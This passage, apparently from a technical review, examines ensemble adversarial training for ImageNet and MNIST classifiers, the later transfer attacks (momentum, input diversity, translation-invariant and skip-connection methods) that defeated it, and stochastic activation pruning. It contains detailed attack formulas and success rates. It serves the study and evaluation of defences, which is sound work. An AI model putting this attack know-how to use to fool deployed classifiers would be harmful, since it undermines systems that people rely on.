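The method weakens the incentive for masking but does not remove it. The first term in the loss still rewards masking, though it has only a third or a quarter of the weight.

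### Training time and clean accuracy

In principle, each batch takes less computation on average than in ordinary single-step training. The perturbations from fixed networks do not depend on the new network's weights, so a defender can compute the gradients for them once for the whole training set and store them. With n sources, only one batch in n needs an extra gradient during training.

Tramèr and colleagues kept all the networks in memory rather than storing the gradients, and halved the batch size from 32 to 16 to make room. The two Inception v3 networks took 280 epochs to converge, compared with the 187 that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had reported for single-step training of the same design. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the slower convergence to the smaller batches and the harder training examples, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Inception ResNet v2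 took 175 epochs, compared with about 160 for a baseline.

The new networks were also slightly less accurate on clean images than networks trained with single-step adversarial training. The error rate was higher by 1.6 percentage points for Inception v3 with two fixed networks, by 2.2 points with three, and by 0.4 points for Inception ResNet v2.

### A bound on the loss from future attacks

Resisting perturbations from the fixed networks is useful only if it carries over to attackers who use other networks. Tramèr and colleagues supported this with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from data of one kind and then face data of another. Here each fixed network supplies one kind of training data, 𝒜₁ to 𝒜ₖ, and a future attacker supplies a new kind, 𝒜\*. With probability at least 1 − p,

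$$\big|R(h)-\hat R(h)\big|\;\le\;D+2R_N+c\,\sqrt{\ln(1/p)\,/\,N}\qquad\text{for every }h\text{ in }\mathcal H$$

ℋ is the set of networks that the chosen design can produce with different weights. On the left, the training risk R̂ is the average loss of a network h on N altered training images, with equal numbers from each fixed network. R is the expected loss of h on the future attacker's images. If the right-hand side is small, a network with a low training risk will also have a low expected loss under the future attack.

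The first term on the right is the discrepancy between the training attacks and the future one:

$$D=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{\mathcal A_i}\big[h_1(x')=h_2(x')\big]-\Pr_{\mathcal A^*}\big[h_1(x')=h_2(x')\big]\Big|$$

To compute the discrepancy, one would find the two networks in ℋ whose rate of giving the same answer differs most between a training attack and the future attack. Suppose there is one training attack, and two networks agree on 90% of its images but only 60% of the future attacker's. The discrepancy is then at least 0.3, so the bound allows the future loss to be at least 0.3 higher than the training risk.

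The second term contains the Rademacher complexity, R_N, which measures how well networks in ℋ can fit random labels on N images. It approaches zero as N grows. The last term accounts for the chance that the training sample was unrepresentative. It includes a constant, c, whose value the theorem doesn't specify. If c is 1, the last term is about 0.002 for ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images and p = 0.01.

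The sample term is therefore harmless, but the other two are not. A design that can memorise random labels for its whole training set is so complex that the second term can reach the largest possible loss by itself. The discrepancy can also be very large, because it is calculated from the worst pair of networks in ℋ. A very flexible design probably includes two networks that agree on almost all of one attacker's images and disagree on almost all of another's, even if training would never produce those two. For networks of this size, the bound may not rule out any level of loss.

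The theorem also does not cover the whole method, because it assumes that all the training images come from fixed networks. Tramèr and colleagues gave no numerical values for its terms. They acknowledged that stronger guarantees for ImageNet seemed out of reach and turned to experiments.

Even so, the discrepancy term shows which assumption the defence depends on. Tramèr and colleagues' informal version of the theorem requires that the future attacker not be "much stronger" on average than the attackers in training. The formal version requires the attacks to be similar, which is a different condition. An attacker who follows the new network's own gradient, or who finds a better way to make perturbations transfer, may be unlike any in training.

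### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues tested transfer from three networks that were not used in training: Inception v4, ResNet v1 (50) and ResNet v2 (101). They ran five attacks (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, FGSM repeated in small steps, and PGD) on each network and on all three combined, for a total of 20. They attacked 10,000 images from the test set with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The last column below gives the highest of the 20 error rates.

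| Network and training | Clean images | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
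| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Even ordinary networks misclassify about a fifth of clean images, so the extra errors an attack causes are more informative than the total error rate. After single-step adversarial training, the worst transfer attack added 18.8 percentage points to Inception v3's clean error rate. After ensemble adversarial training, it added 10.4 points with two fixed networks and 9.2 with three. For Inception ResNet v2, the increase fell from 14.7 points to 6.8. Ensemble adversarial training thus removed about half of the extra errors that the worst transfer attack caused after single-step training.

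The gain on Inception ResNet v2 is better evidence than the Inception v3 results that robustness carries over to unfamiliar networks. The fixed networks used to train Inception ResNet v2 both had Inception designs, while two of the three held-out networks used to attack it were ResNets. The Inception v3 networks had trained on perturbations from a 50-layer ResNet, which is similar to the ResNets in the test. All the held-out networks had the same training data as the target, which gave the attacker a slight advantage.

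Ensemble adversarial training also reduced a sign of gradient masking in the last two columns, a white-box error rate below the black-box one. For Inception v3, the white-box rate was 14.2 points lower with single-step training and 4 points lower with two fixed networks, but almost 10 points higher with three. For Inception ResNet v2, it was still 1 point lower after ensemble training.

These results depend on how strong the transfer attacks were. The strongest in the set were FGSM attacks, which need only one gradient. Attacks with more steps transferred less well, and so did those with a random first step. Adding a random step to Step-LL perturbations from Inception v4 lowered the error rate of the single-step-trained Inception v3 from 36.3% to 31.4%. Combining the three held-out networks did not help the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found similar results with smaller budgets and with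 Inception ResNet v2 as the surrogate. But they ran their tests before researchers had developed multi-step attacks that transfer well, and they acknowledged in a note added in April 2020 that such attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of their networks.

### Results on MNIST

The MNIST experiments used four small network designs and a budget of 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues trained each design with one fixed network of its own type, and again with three fixed networks of different types. They then ran 12 transfer attacks by applying FGSM, repeated FGSM and PGD to a surrogate of each design. The surrogates were trained from different random starting weights, so none was identical to a fixed network used in training.

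The table gives the highest error rate among the 12 attacks. The second column repeats the ratio of single-step to multi-step loss from the previous section, measured after single-step training. A low ratio indicates severe masking.

| Design | FGSM loss ratio | Single-step training | One fixed network | Three fixed networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two convolutional layers | 0% | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
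| B: three convolutional layers, random input deletions | 8% | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| C: two convolutional layers, smooth activations | 0% | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D: fully connected layers | 16% | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

The method helped most where masking had been worst. In designs A and C, using three fixed networks cut the highest error rate by 40% and 51%. In B and D, where single-step training had damaged the gradient less, it cut that rate by 1% and 8%. This supports the idea that the method works by preventing masking, but only four designs were tested, and the average error rates fit the pattern less well. Design D's average over the 12 attacks fell substantially with three fixed networks, from 23.5% to 15.6%.

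Tramèr and colleagues named only design B as an exception to the gains, but design D also did worse when trained with a single fixed network than with single-step training. Its highest error rate rose by 6.1 points and its average by 4.5. One possible reason is that a second network of the same nearly linear type added little to what the new network's own gradient already provided.

MNIST is also an unusually easy test of this kind of robustness. More than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly black or white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding every pixel to black or white removes most perturbations of up to 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues applied this rounding to a network without adversarial training and measured an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box repeated FGSM attack, but no similarly simple defence was known for ImageNet.

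### The NIPS 2017 competition

Independent attackers then tested the defence at the 2017 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, then known as NIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Some teams submitted programs that altered images, others submitted classifiers, and the organisers ran every classifier on the output of every attack. The attackers could not query the classifiers. They could change each pixel by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, with the limit chosen at random for each batch of 100 images, so the average limit was well below the 16 used in the ImageNet experiments.

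The organisers supplied the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 as a baseline. Kurakin and Goodfellow had helped develop the method and were also among the organisers, but the attacks came from outside teams. In the first development round, the network finished first of 70 entries, with an average accuracy of 95.3% over all the attacks, compared with 89.9% for the second-placed defence. The test images were deliberately easy, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly without any attack.

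Tramèr and colleagues then published the network's weights, so attackers in later rounds could compute its gradients and defenders could build on it. In the final round, which had 107 defences and 156 attacks, the unmodified network came 56th. Kurakin and colleagues ranked the defences by average accuracy, but also calculated each defence's accuracy against the single attack that lowered it most.

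| Final rank and team | Use of ensemble-trained networks | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, TSAIL | Two of four networks, each behind a denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2, iyswim | One network, after random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4, erko | Several networks, after a smoothing filter | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24, Rafael Moraes | One network, after random changes to the image | 87.2% | 53.6% |
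| 56, baseline | One network, unmodified | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner's average happens to equal the baseline's score from the first round, but the images and attacks were different. The baseline's fall to 77.3% has at least two possible causes, better attacks and the release of its weights, and the scores are not enough to separate their effects. An accuracy of 1.9% under one attack suggests that some team used the published weights directly. The final-round score therefore does not measure black-box robustness alone.

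Averages also make a defence in this kind of contest look stronger than it is, because they include weak attacks. Of the 156 attacks, 65 aimed for a particular wrong answer, which is much harder to achieve by transfer than just any wrong answer. A real attacker would use the best method available, so the last column is more relevant to a defender.

Tramèr and colleagues argued that defences built on their method did better in the worst case, and contrasted the 53.6% with the winner's 11.8%. But the winning entry also used ensemble-trained networks, which weakens the comparison. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the winning team's paper, lists two among the entry's four networks. The baseline, which had no protection besides ensemble adversarial training, did worse than the winner in the worst case. Most of the 53.6% must therefore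 have come from the random changes to the image, or from the attackers' ignorance of them.

Some competitors' attacks were much stronger than those in the ImageNet experiments. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, ran a multi-step attack on seven networks at once, including the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, and randomly distorted the image at each step. At a budget of 16/255, the resulting images fooled the Inception v3 trained with two fixed networks 62.8% of the time and the one trained with three 58.1% of the time, although neither was among the seven. The highest error rates in the original transfer tests had been 34.0% and 33.4%. The increase is large, although the test images differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. An increase would also be expected from the discrepancy term, since Huang's attack was unlike the single-step perturbations from ordinary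 networks used in training.

The ensemble-trained networks still resisted better than undefended ones, since the same attack fooled an ordinary Inception v4 91.7% of the time.

### White-box attacks and the remaining masking

Tramèr and colleagues reported that white-box attacks with a random first step or several gradient steps succeeded about as often on their new networks as on the single-step-trained Inception v3. They gave no figures for the new networks, but the earlier network's error rate under R+Step-LL, the attack with a random first step, was 64.8%.

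Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose defence came fourth in the competition, published some figures in the competition report. He adapted an attack by Carlini and Wagner to change each pixel by at most 16. He computed the perturbations first on seven ordinary networks, and then on a group of four adversarially trained networks that included the targets. The error rates were as follows.

| Target | From seven ordinary networks | From a group including the target |
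|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, single-step | 41.3% | 100% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 38.1% | 100% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 23.8% | 94.4% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 160 images, so the 3-point gain in the first column could be due to chance. Even with a small sample, the second column clearly shows that the new networks had adversarial examples near almost every image and that an attacker with the weights could find them.

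Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had conjectured that networks would need to be larger to resist multi-step white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued that these attacks mattered in the black-box setting only if their perturbations transferred reliably between models, and they had found that the perturbations did not.

Masking became milder but did not disappear. The table gives the ratio of single-step to multi-step loss on ImageNet.

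| Design | Ordinary training | Single-step training | Two fixed networks | Three fixed networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 19% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 17% | 8% | 14% | not trained |

When Inception v3 was trained with three fixed networks, its ratio almost returned to that of an ordinary network. The ratio was still low because Step-LL is a weak attack even without gradient masking. Two gradient steps also became more effective than a random step followed by one gradient step, so the local gradient was again more useful to the attack than a random direction.

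The ratios help to explain why a third fixed network did so little for black-box robustness. It lowered the worst transferred error rate from 34.0% to 33.4%, a difference that could be sampling error with 10,000 images. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the variety of perturbations helps only marginally and that most of the gain comes from separating the perturbations from the network being trained. Two fixed networks already did that for two-thirds of the altered images, and the third raised the share only to three-quarters. The third network, an Inception ResNet v2, also came from a family already represented among the sources. On MNIST, too, a single fixed network gave design A nearly all of its improvement.

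The white-box Step-LL error rate rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the increase to the smaller share of white-box examples in training, which fell from a third to a quarter. But reduced gradient masking would also raise the error rate, because a more informative gradient helps Step-LL find more of the existing adversarial examples. Part of the increase may therefore reflect a more accurate measurement rather than a loss of robustness.

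Tramèr and colleagues got a more favourable result when they repeated their search for perpendicular perturbations that fool the network. For an ordinary Inception v3, they found more than 50 such directions for 30% of images. After training with two fixed networks, only a small fraction of images had many of them, and the sharp split between images that had appeared after single-step training was gone. They took this as a sign of greater robustness. However, the search relies on the gradient, so any remaining gradient masking would also lower the count, and Berdibekov's white-box results show that adversarial examples were still easy to find by other means.

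The original experiments also left out attackers who query the target. Tramèr and colleagues noted that if the target returns its confidence in each class, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image and comparing the confidences returned. The attacker could then run R+FGSM without the weights, exploiting the white-box weakness in a black-box setting.

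## How did ensemble adversarial training fare against later attacks?

Better transfer attacks appeared before ensemble adversarial training was presented at ICLR in 2018. By 2020, one such attack had cut the accuracy of the most robust ImageNet network trained with the method to 22%. The attackers had found better ways to compute perturbations on their surrogate models, without a larger budget or access to the target's weights.

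### Why the first transfer attacks were weak

The strongest attacks in the original ImageNet tests took a single step. Extra steps make an attack more effective on the surrogate, the network used to craft it, but at the time they made it less effective on other networks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) eased this trade-off by adding momentum to the steps, and its method won both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 competition.

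Dong and colleagues measured this trade-off with Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and an undefended Inception v4 on 28.2%. Taking ten smaller steps instead fooled the surrogate on 100% of images but Inception v4 on only 22.8%. They compared this to overfitting. Different networks have similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small regions of error that the others don't share. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient closely at every step can easily end up in one of the surrogate's own regions, where the image fools only the surrogate.

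Tramèr and colleagues had discounted multi-step attacks because the ones they tested transferred badly between models, but other researchers soon developed multi-step attacks that transferred better.

### Momentum

The momentum attack keeps a running total of past gradients and moves each pixel according to the sign of the total:

$$g^{t+1}=\mu\,g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(g^{t+1}\big)$$

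Here θ stands for the surrogate's weights, and the total g starts at zero. The attack divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, because gradient size varies between steps and a large gradient could otherwise dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the attack is ordinary repeated FGSM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. Dong and colleagues found that transfer was best near μ = 1. They set the step size α to ε/T for T steps, so the perturbation can't exceed the budget ε.

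Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient alternates between +3 and −2 over ten steps. Repeated FGSM moves the pixel up and down by equal amounts, so it ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 and so on, which are always positive, so the pixel moves up at every step and uses the whole budget.

Dong and colleagues confirmed that momentum made successive perturbations point in more similar directions. They thought this steadiness helped the attack escape regions of error peculiar to the surrogate. They also offered the simpler explanation, illustrated by the example, that steadier movement produces a perturbation with a greater Euclidean length, which may help it transfer. Momentum raised the success rate on the undefended Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled the surrogate every time.

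### Varied, shifted and scaled inputs

Another group of attacks changes the image before computing each gradient. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes an attack that applies a random transformation to the image at every step, such as resizing and padding it. A perturbation that still works after such changes must fool the surrogate across a region of similar images. The paper's hypothesis is that networks trained on the same data have similar decision boundaries, so an image well inside such a region is more likely to fool another network. Combined with momentum and several surrogates, the method averaged 73.0% success against leading defences and official baselines from the NIPS competition, 6.6 percentage points more than the contest's winning attack.

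*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) presented an attack designed for defended networks. Dong and colleagues mapped the image regions that each network relied on for its answer. The maps were similar for ordinary networks but different for defended ones, so a perturbation fitted to an ordinary surrogate could miss the regions that mattered to a defended target. They therefore sought a single perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image.

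Shifts of up to k pixels in each direction give (2k + 1)² copies, or 225 when k is 7. Computing a gradient for each would be slow. But a small shift barely changes the surrogate's gradient, so the attack can compute one gradient and average shifted copies of that instead. This amounts to blurring the gradient with a fixed grid of weights W:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(W*\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

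The asterisk stands for convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. Combined with other techniques, the method fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average.

Later measurements support the claim that shifting is especially useful against defended networks. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used a 152-layer ResNet as the surrogate. Adding shifts to PGD raised its success rate from 26.6% to 38.0% on an ordinary Inception v3, but from 12.5% to 45.4% on the Inception v3 trained with two fixed networks. There may be a simpler explanation than the one based on image regions. The blur removes fine detail from the perturbation, and a network trained on single-step perturbations may have learned to resist fine-grained noise but not smoother patterns.

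Other attacks average gradients over copies of the image with scaled-down pixel values. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, also varied the image's resolution. Their attack blurs the image, then discards alternate rows, alternate columns or both, and repeats the process on the smallest result. It enlarges the six reduced copies to the original size and averages their gradients with that of the original image, so ten steps need 70 gradients.

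### Several surrogates at once

An image that fools several networks has a better chance of fooling one more. The momentum attack combines K surrogates by averaging their logits:

$$\ell(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\ell_k(x),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1$$

Dong and colleagues found this better than averaging the networks' probabilities or losses. When they used three other networks to attack an undefended Inception v3, this method succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses.

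Tramèr and colleagues gained nothing from combining their three held-out networks, and results in the momentum paper suggest a reason. Combining surrogates did little for FGSM, the kind of attack that was strongest in Tramèr's tests, perhaps because a single step is too crude to use what several networks have in common. Against the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, FGSM succeeded on 7.5% of images with the best single surrogate and 6.4% with six. The momentum attack succeeded on 15.7% with the best single surrogate and 23.3% with six.

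Wu and colleagues improved the surrogate's gradient in another way. Each block of a residual network adds a correction f(z) to its input z, so the gradient contains a factor of 1 + f′ for every block. The 1 comes from the "skip connection", which carries z forward unchanged. Their attack multiplies f′ by a constant γ, which is less than 1, so that a larger share of the gradient comes through the skip connections. They believe these connections expose simple image features that different networks share.

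### Success rates from 2017 to 2026

Researchers have run most of these attacks on the three networks that Tramèr and colleagues released. Their names in attack papers are Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 (Inception v3 trained with two and three fixed networks) and IncRes-v2ens (Inception ResNet v2). The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded with a budget of 16/255. The 2017 results come from Dong and colleagues' momentum paper, the 2020 results from Wu and colleagues, and the 2025 results from Guo and colleagues.

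| Date | Attack | Surrogates | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | FGSM | Inception v3 | 11.3% | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| October 2017 | Repeated FGSM | Inception v3 | 7.5% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| October 2017 | Momentum | Inception v3 | 15.1% | 15.2% | 7.8% |
| October 2017 | Momentum | Six networks | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| February 2020 | Momentum | ResNet-152 | 24.2% | 22.0% | 16.1% |
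| February 2020 | Shifts and skip connections | ResNet-152 | 52.6% | 52.8% | 44.0% |
| February 2020 | Shifts and skip connections | Three networks | 87.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| July 2025 | Resolution changes, shuffled blocks | Inception v3 | 84.9% | 83.7% | 67.3% |
| July 2025 | Resolution changes; varied, shifted and scaled inputs | Inception v3 and v4 | 89.5% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| July 2025 | Resolution changes, shuffled blocks | Inception v3 and v4 | 92.5% | 92.2% | 83.5% |

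"Shuffled blocks" means cutting the image into four blocks, then rearranging and slightly rotating them before computing a gradient. All the 2025 attacks also use momentum.

The rows are not strictly comparable. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. Wu and colleagues required only the surrogates to classify the images correctly, so their success rates may include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. Guo and colleagues say only that their 1,000 images were randomly selected from a set used in earlier work. Two of the six surrogates in the fourth row are the other ensemble-trained networks, which an attacker could download, while the later rows use only ordinary networks as surrogates.

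The first two papers both ran the momentum attack from a 152-layer ResNet. Dong and colleagues reported success rates of 22.1%, 21.7% and 12.9% on the three targets, and the 2020 paper reported 24.2%, 22.0% and 16.1%. The results are within about 3 points of each other, although the setups differed in several ways, including the number of steps. A difference of a few points between papers may therefore mean nothing, but the rise on IncRes-v2ens from 23.3% in 2017 to 77.8% in 2020 is far too large to come from the choice of images.

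Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran attacks from more than a hundred papers under common settings and found that some newer ones did no better than established baselines. One gradient-based method averaged 36.3% success across their targets, compared with 38.3% for the 2017 momentum attack. Claims of record performance therefore need caution, including the claim in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) that one of its attacks transfers better than any other optimisation-based attack.

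### How much protection remained

Tramèr and colleagues maintain that ensemble adversarial training still improves robustness against the newer attacks. Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this claim, because they used the same three surrogate models to attack ordinary and ensemble-trained networks of the same designs.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inc-v3ens3 | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | IncRes-v2ens |
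|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 66.0% | 37.6% | 53.9% | 23.5% |
| Momentum | 83.3% | 54.7% | 76.5% | 39.3% |
| Varied inputs | 87.5% | 65.3% | 81.1% | 46.4% |
| Shifted inputs | 67.2% | 75.0% | 56.8% | 66.2% |
| Most successful combination | 93.1% | 87.7% | 88.3% | 77.8% |

Against PGD, the defence lowered the attack's success rate by about 30 percentage points for both Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2. Against shifted inputs, it appears to have raised the success rate, although the attacks used 20 steps on defended networks and only ten on ordinary ones. A sensible attacker would choose the most successful attack for each target, which combined skip connections with varied inputs on the ordinary networks and with shifted inputs on the defended ones. Under those attacks, the defence lowered the success rate by only 5 points for Inception v3 and 11 for Inception ResNet v2.

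These figures compare ensemble adversarial training with no defence. The evidence that it improves on single-step adversarial training, which it was meant to replace, still comes mainly from the original tests. In those tests, it removed about half of the extra errors caused by the worst transfer attack.

### What the failures say about masking

None of the successful transfer attacks shows that the ensemble-trained networks had masked gradients. A transfer attack uses the surrogate's gradient rather than the target's, so its success shows only that the target has adversarial examples within the budget. Detecting masking requires comparing that success with a white-box attack's. A white-box attack in the NIPS competition report had fooled Inc-v3ens3 on every image and IncRes-v2ens on 94.4%, more than any transfer attack in the table, so the gradients of these networks were good enough for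 a strong attack to use. The evidence that some masking remained comes instead from the low ratios of single-step to multi-step loss.

The original test attacks were weak. The clearest evidence comes from comparing attacks that used the same surrogate design. With an ordinary Inception v3 as the only surrogate, the success rate on Inc-v3ens3 was 11.3% for FGSM in 2017 and 84.9% for the best single-surrogate attack in 2025. Inc-v3ens3 had even been trained on perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3. That training made it resistant to one way of using that network's gradient, but other ways still worked.

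This was also the weak point in the theoretical bound, which limits the loss from a future attack only if that attack resembles the ones used in training. On IncRes-v2ens, the success rate of attacks transferred from an Inception v3 surrogate rose from 4.8% to 67.3%. If the 4.8% for FGSM is close to the network's error on its training attacks, the right-hand side of the bound must be at least 0.6 when the loss is the error rate. The bound can still hold, because its discrepancy term or complexity term may be that large, but it then guarantees very little. Tramèr and colleagues' informal condition, that the future attacker should not be "much stronger", was plainly not met.

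### The revised claim

Tramèr and colleagues had claimed robustness only against what they called non-interactive black-box attackers. Such an attacker knows the target's design and training procedure, including the designs of the fixed networks, and can draw images from the same distribution as the training data, but does not have the target's weights and cannot query it. White-box attacks on these networks therefore do not refute the claim, but the transfer attacks do count against it because this attacker could carry them out.

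The researchers revised their paper accordingly. In the abstract, they changed "strong" robustness to black-box attacks to "stronger" robustness, and added a warning that more elaborate attacks reduce the networks' accuracy. In the results section, they had claimed better robustness to all attacks from the held-out networks, but now claim it only for the attacks they tried. A new section on later work is dated April 2020, so the other changes probably date from then too. Some copies of the abstract include the warning but still say "strong".

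The new section gives the accuracy of IncRes-v2ens under the strongest known attack as 22%, which matches the 77.8% attack success rate that Wu and colleagues measured. In the original tests, the model's accuracy under the strongest transfer attack was 73%.

The defence did better against one other kind of black-box attack, in which a trained network generates the perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues cite 2018 work in which ensemble adversarial training resisted such attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, often better than training on multi-step examples did. Both datasets are much easier than ImageNet.

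### Attackers who send queries

An attacker who can query the target could in principle do better than any transfer attack, but the simplest way to estimate the target's gradient from its confidences takes many queries. An Inception network takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. Changing them one at a time would require about that many queries for one gradient, though other methods need fewer.

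Tramèr and colleagues added that this approach fails if the target returns only its final answer. But final answers are enough for the Boundary Attack and for training a substitute network, and ensemble adversarial training offers no particular protection against either. In the white-box results, almost every image had an adversarial example within the budget, which suggests that a patient attacker could succeed on nearly all of them.

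The main obstacle to query attacks is the number of queries they need, which is why the momentum paper and Wu and colleagues both set them aside. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the queries could reveal the attacker. Neither the original tests nor the later transfer results measure the threat from query attacks.

### Multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet

Multi-step adversarial training takes a lot of compute, but other researchers had managed it on ImageNet by 2019. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting networks had modest but real robustness to white-box attacks, and that this superseded their own results. They also described multi-step training as the state of the art against black-box attacks.

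Recent ImageNet work often uses much smaller budgets. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, tests ImageNet networks with white-box and query attacks from the AutoAttack suite at 4/255, a quarter of the budget in the transfer tests. This difference matters because transfer success in the momentum paper rose roughly in proportion to the budget. A RobustBench score is harder to achieve because the attacker has the weights, but easier because the attacker can change each pixel less. It therefore can't be compared with the 22% for IncRes-v2ens to measure how much better the newer networks are.

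Wang and colleagues provide a closer comparison, having attacked an adversarially trained network with a budget of 16/255. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the network's error rate was 40.0% under FGSM, 40.6% under the momentum attack and 49.7% under GRA, a much stronger gradient-based attack. An ordinary Inception v3 had error rates of 32.8%, 37.4% and 81.9% under the same three attacks. The adversarially trained network's error rate was already high under FGSM, and many of those errors may be on images that it would misclassify without any attack. But replacing FGSM with GRA raised its error rate by only 10 points, compared with 49 for the ordinary network. The ensemble-trained networks have not been this stable, although Wang and colleagues' results come from a single surrogate and one family of attacks.

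### Why researchers still attack these networks

The three networks remain popular targets because anyone can download them and compare new results with those going back to 2017. They were also among the strongest ImageNet defences when this line of research began, and Dong and colleagues called them the most robust ImageNet models they knew of.

An attack's success against ensemble-trained models is weak evidence that it will succeed against other defences. In Guo and colleagues' tests, these models make up three of the seven defended targets. A fourth, which randomly resizes and pads the image, comes from a NIPS competition entry built on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. An average over the seven therefore depends heavily on one training method, and an attack that exploits weaknesses particular to that method will look more general than it is.

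Years of testing on the same targets may also have shaped the attacks. A researcher can try several settings and publish the one that works best on the released networks, whereas a true non-interactive attacker gets no such feedback. Wu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by tuning γ on other surrogates. Success rates above 90% on two of the three networks also leave little room to show that one attack is better than another.

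## How does stochastic activation pruning work, and what did its authors measure?

Each time a network classifies an image, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly zeroes some of its activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) and enlarges the others to compensate. SAP does not change the trained weights, so a defender can add it to an existing network without further training. Dhillon and colleagues reported that it made networks more robust even to white-box attacks, but later attacks refuted this claim.

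### The pruning rule

SAP applies the same four steps to every layer:

1. Divide the absolute value of each activation by the sum of all the absolute values in the layer. The results, p₁ to pₙ, add up to 1.
2. Pick an activation at random r times, with pⱼ as the chance of picking activation j each time. The same activation can come up more than once.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
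4. Divide each of the others by 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r, which is its chance of coming up at least once.

The next layer computes its own activations from the altered ones and then goes through the same steps. In symbols, an activation hⱼ changes as follows:

$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|},\qquad h_j\;\to\;\begin{cases}\dfrac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^r} & \text{if } j \text{ comes up at least once}\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

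The divisor has this form because an activation is not picked in a single draw with probability 1 − pⱼ, and so is not picked in any of the r draws with probability (1 − pⱼ)^r.

Suppose a layer has four activations with values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and r is 4. The activations add up to 10, so their chances of being picked on each draw are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Activation | Chance on each draw | Chance of survival | Value if it survives |
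|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.870 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.760 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 3.39 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 2.91 |

If the four draws pick the 4, the 3, the 4 again and the 1, the layer passes on 4.60, 3.95, 0 and 2.91. On average, the layer keeps 2.56 of the four activations.

Larger activations survive more often, but not in proportion to their size. The 4 is only about 2.5 times as likely to survive as the 1. Some later descriptions of the rule are misleading. Athalye and colleagues wrote that SAP drops activations with a probability proportional to their absolute value, which is backwards. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the scaling in its text as division by pⱼ, although its formula has the right divisor.

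The survivors are also much closer in size than the original activations. The largest was four times the smallest before pruning, but only 1.6 times the smallest afterwards. For a very small activation, (1 − pⱼ)^r is close to 1 − r·pⱼ, so the divisor is close to r·pⱼ. If S is the sum of the layer's absolute values, the size of the survivor is then

$$\frac{|h_j|}{r\,p_j}=\frac{|h_j|}{r\,|h_j|/S}=\frac{S}{r}$$

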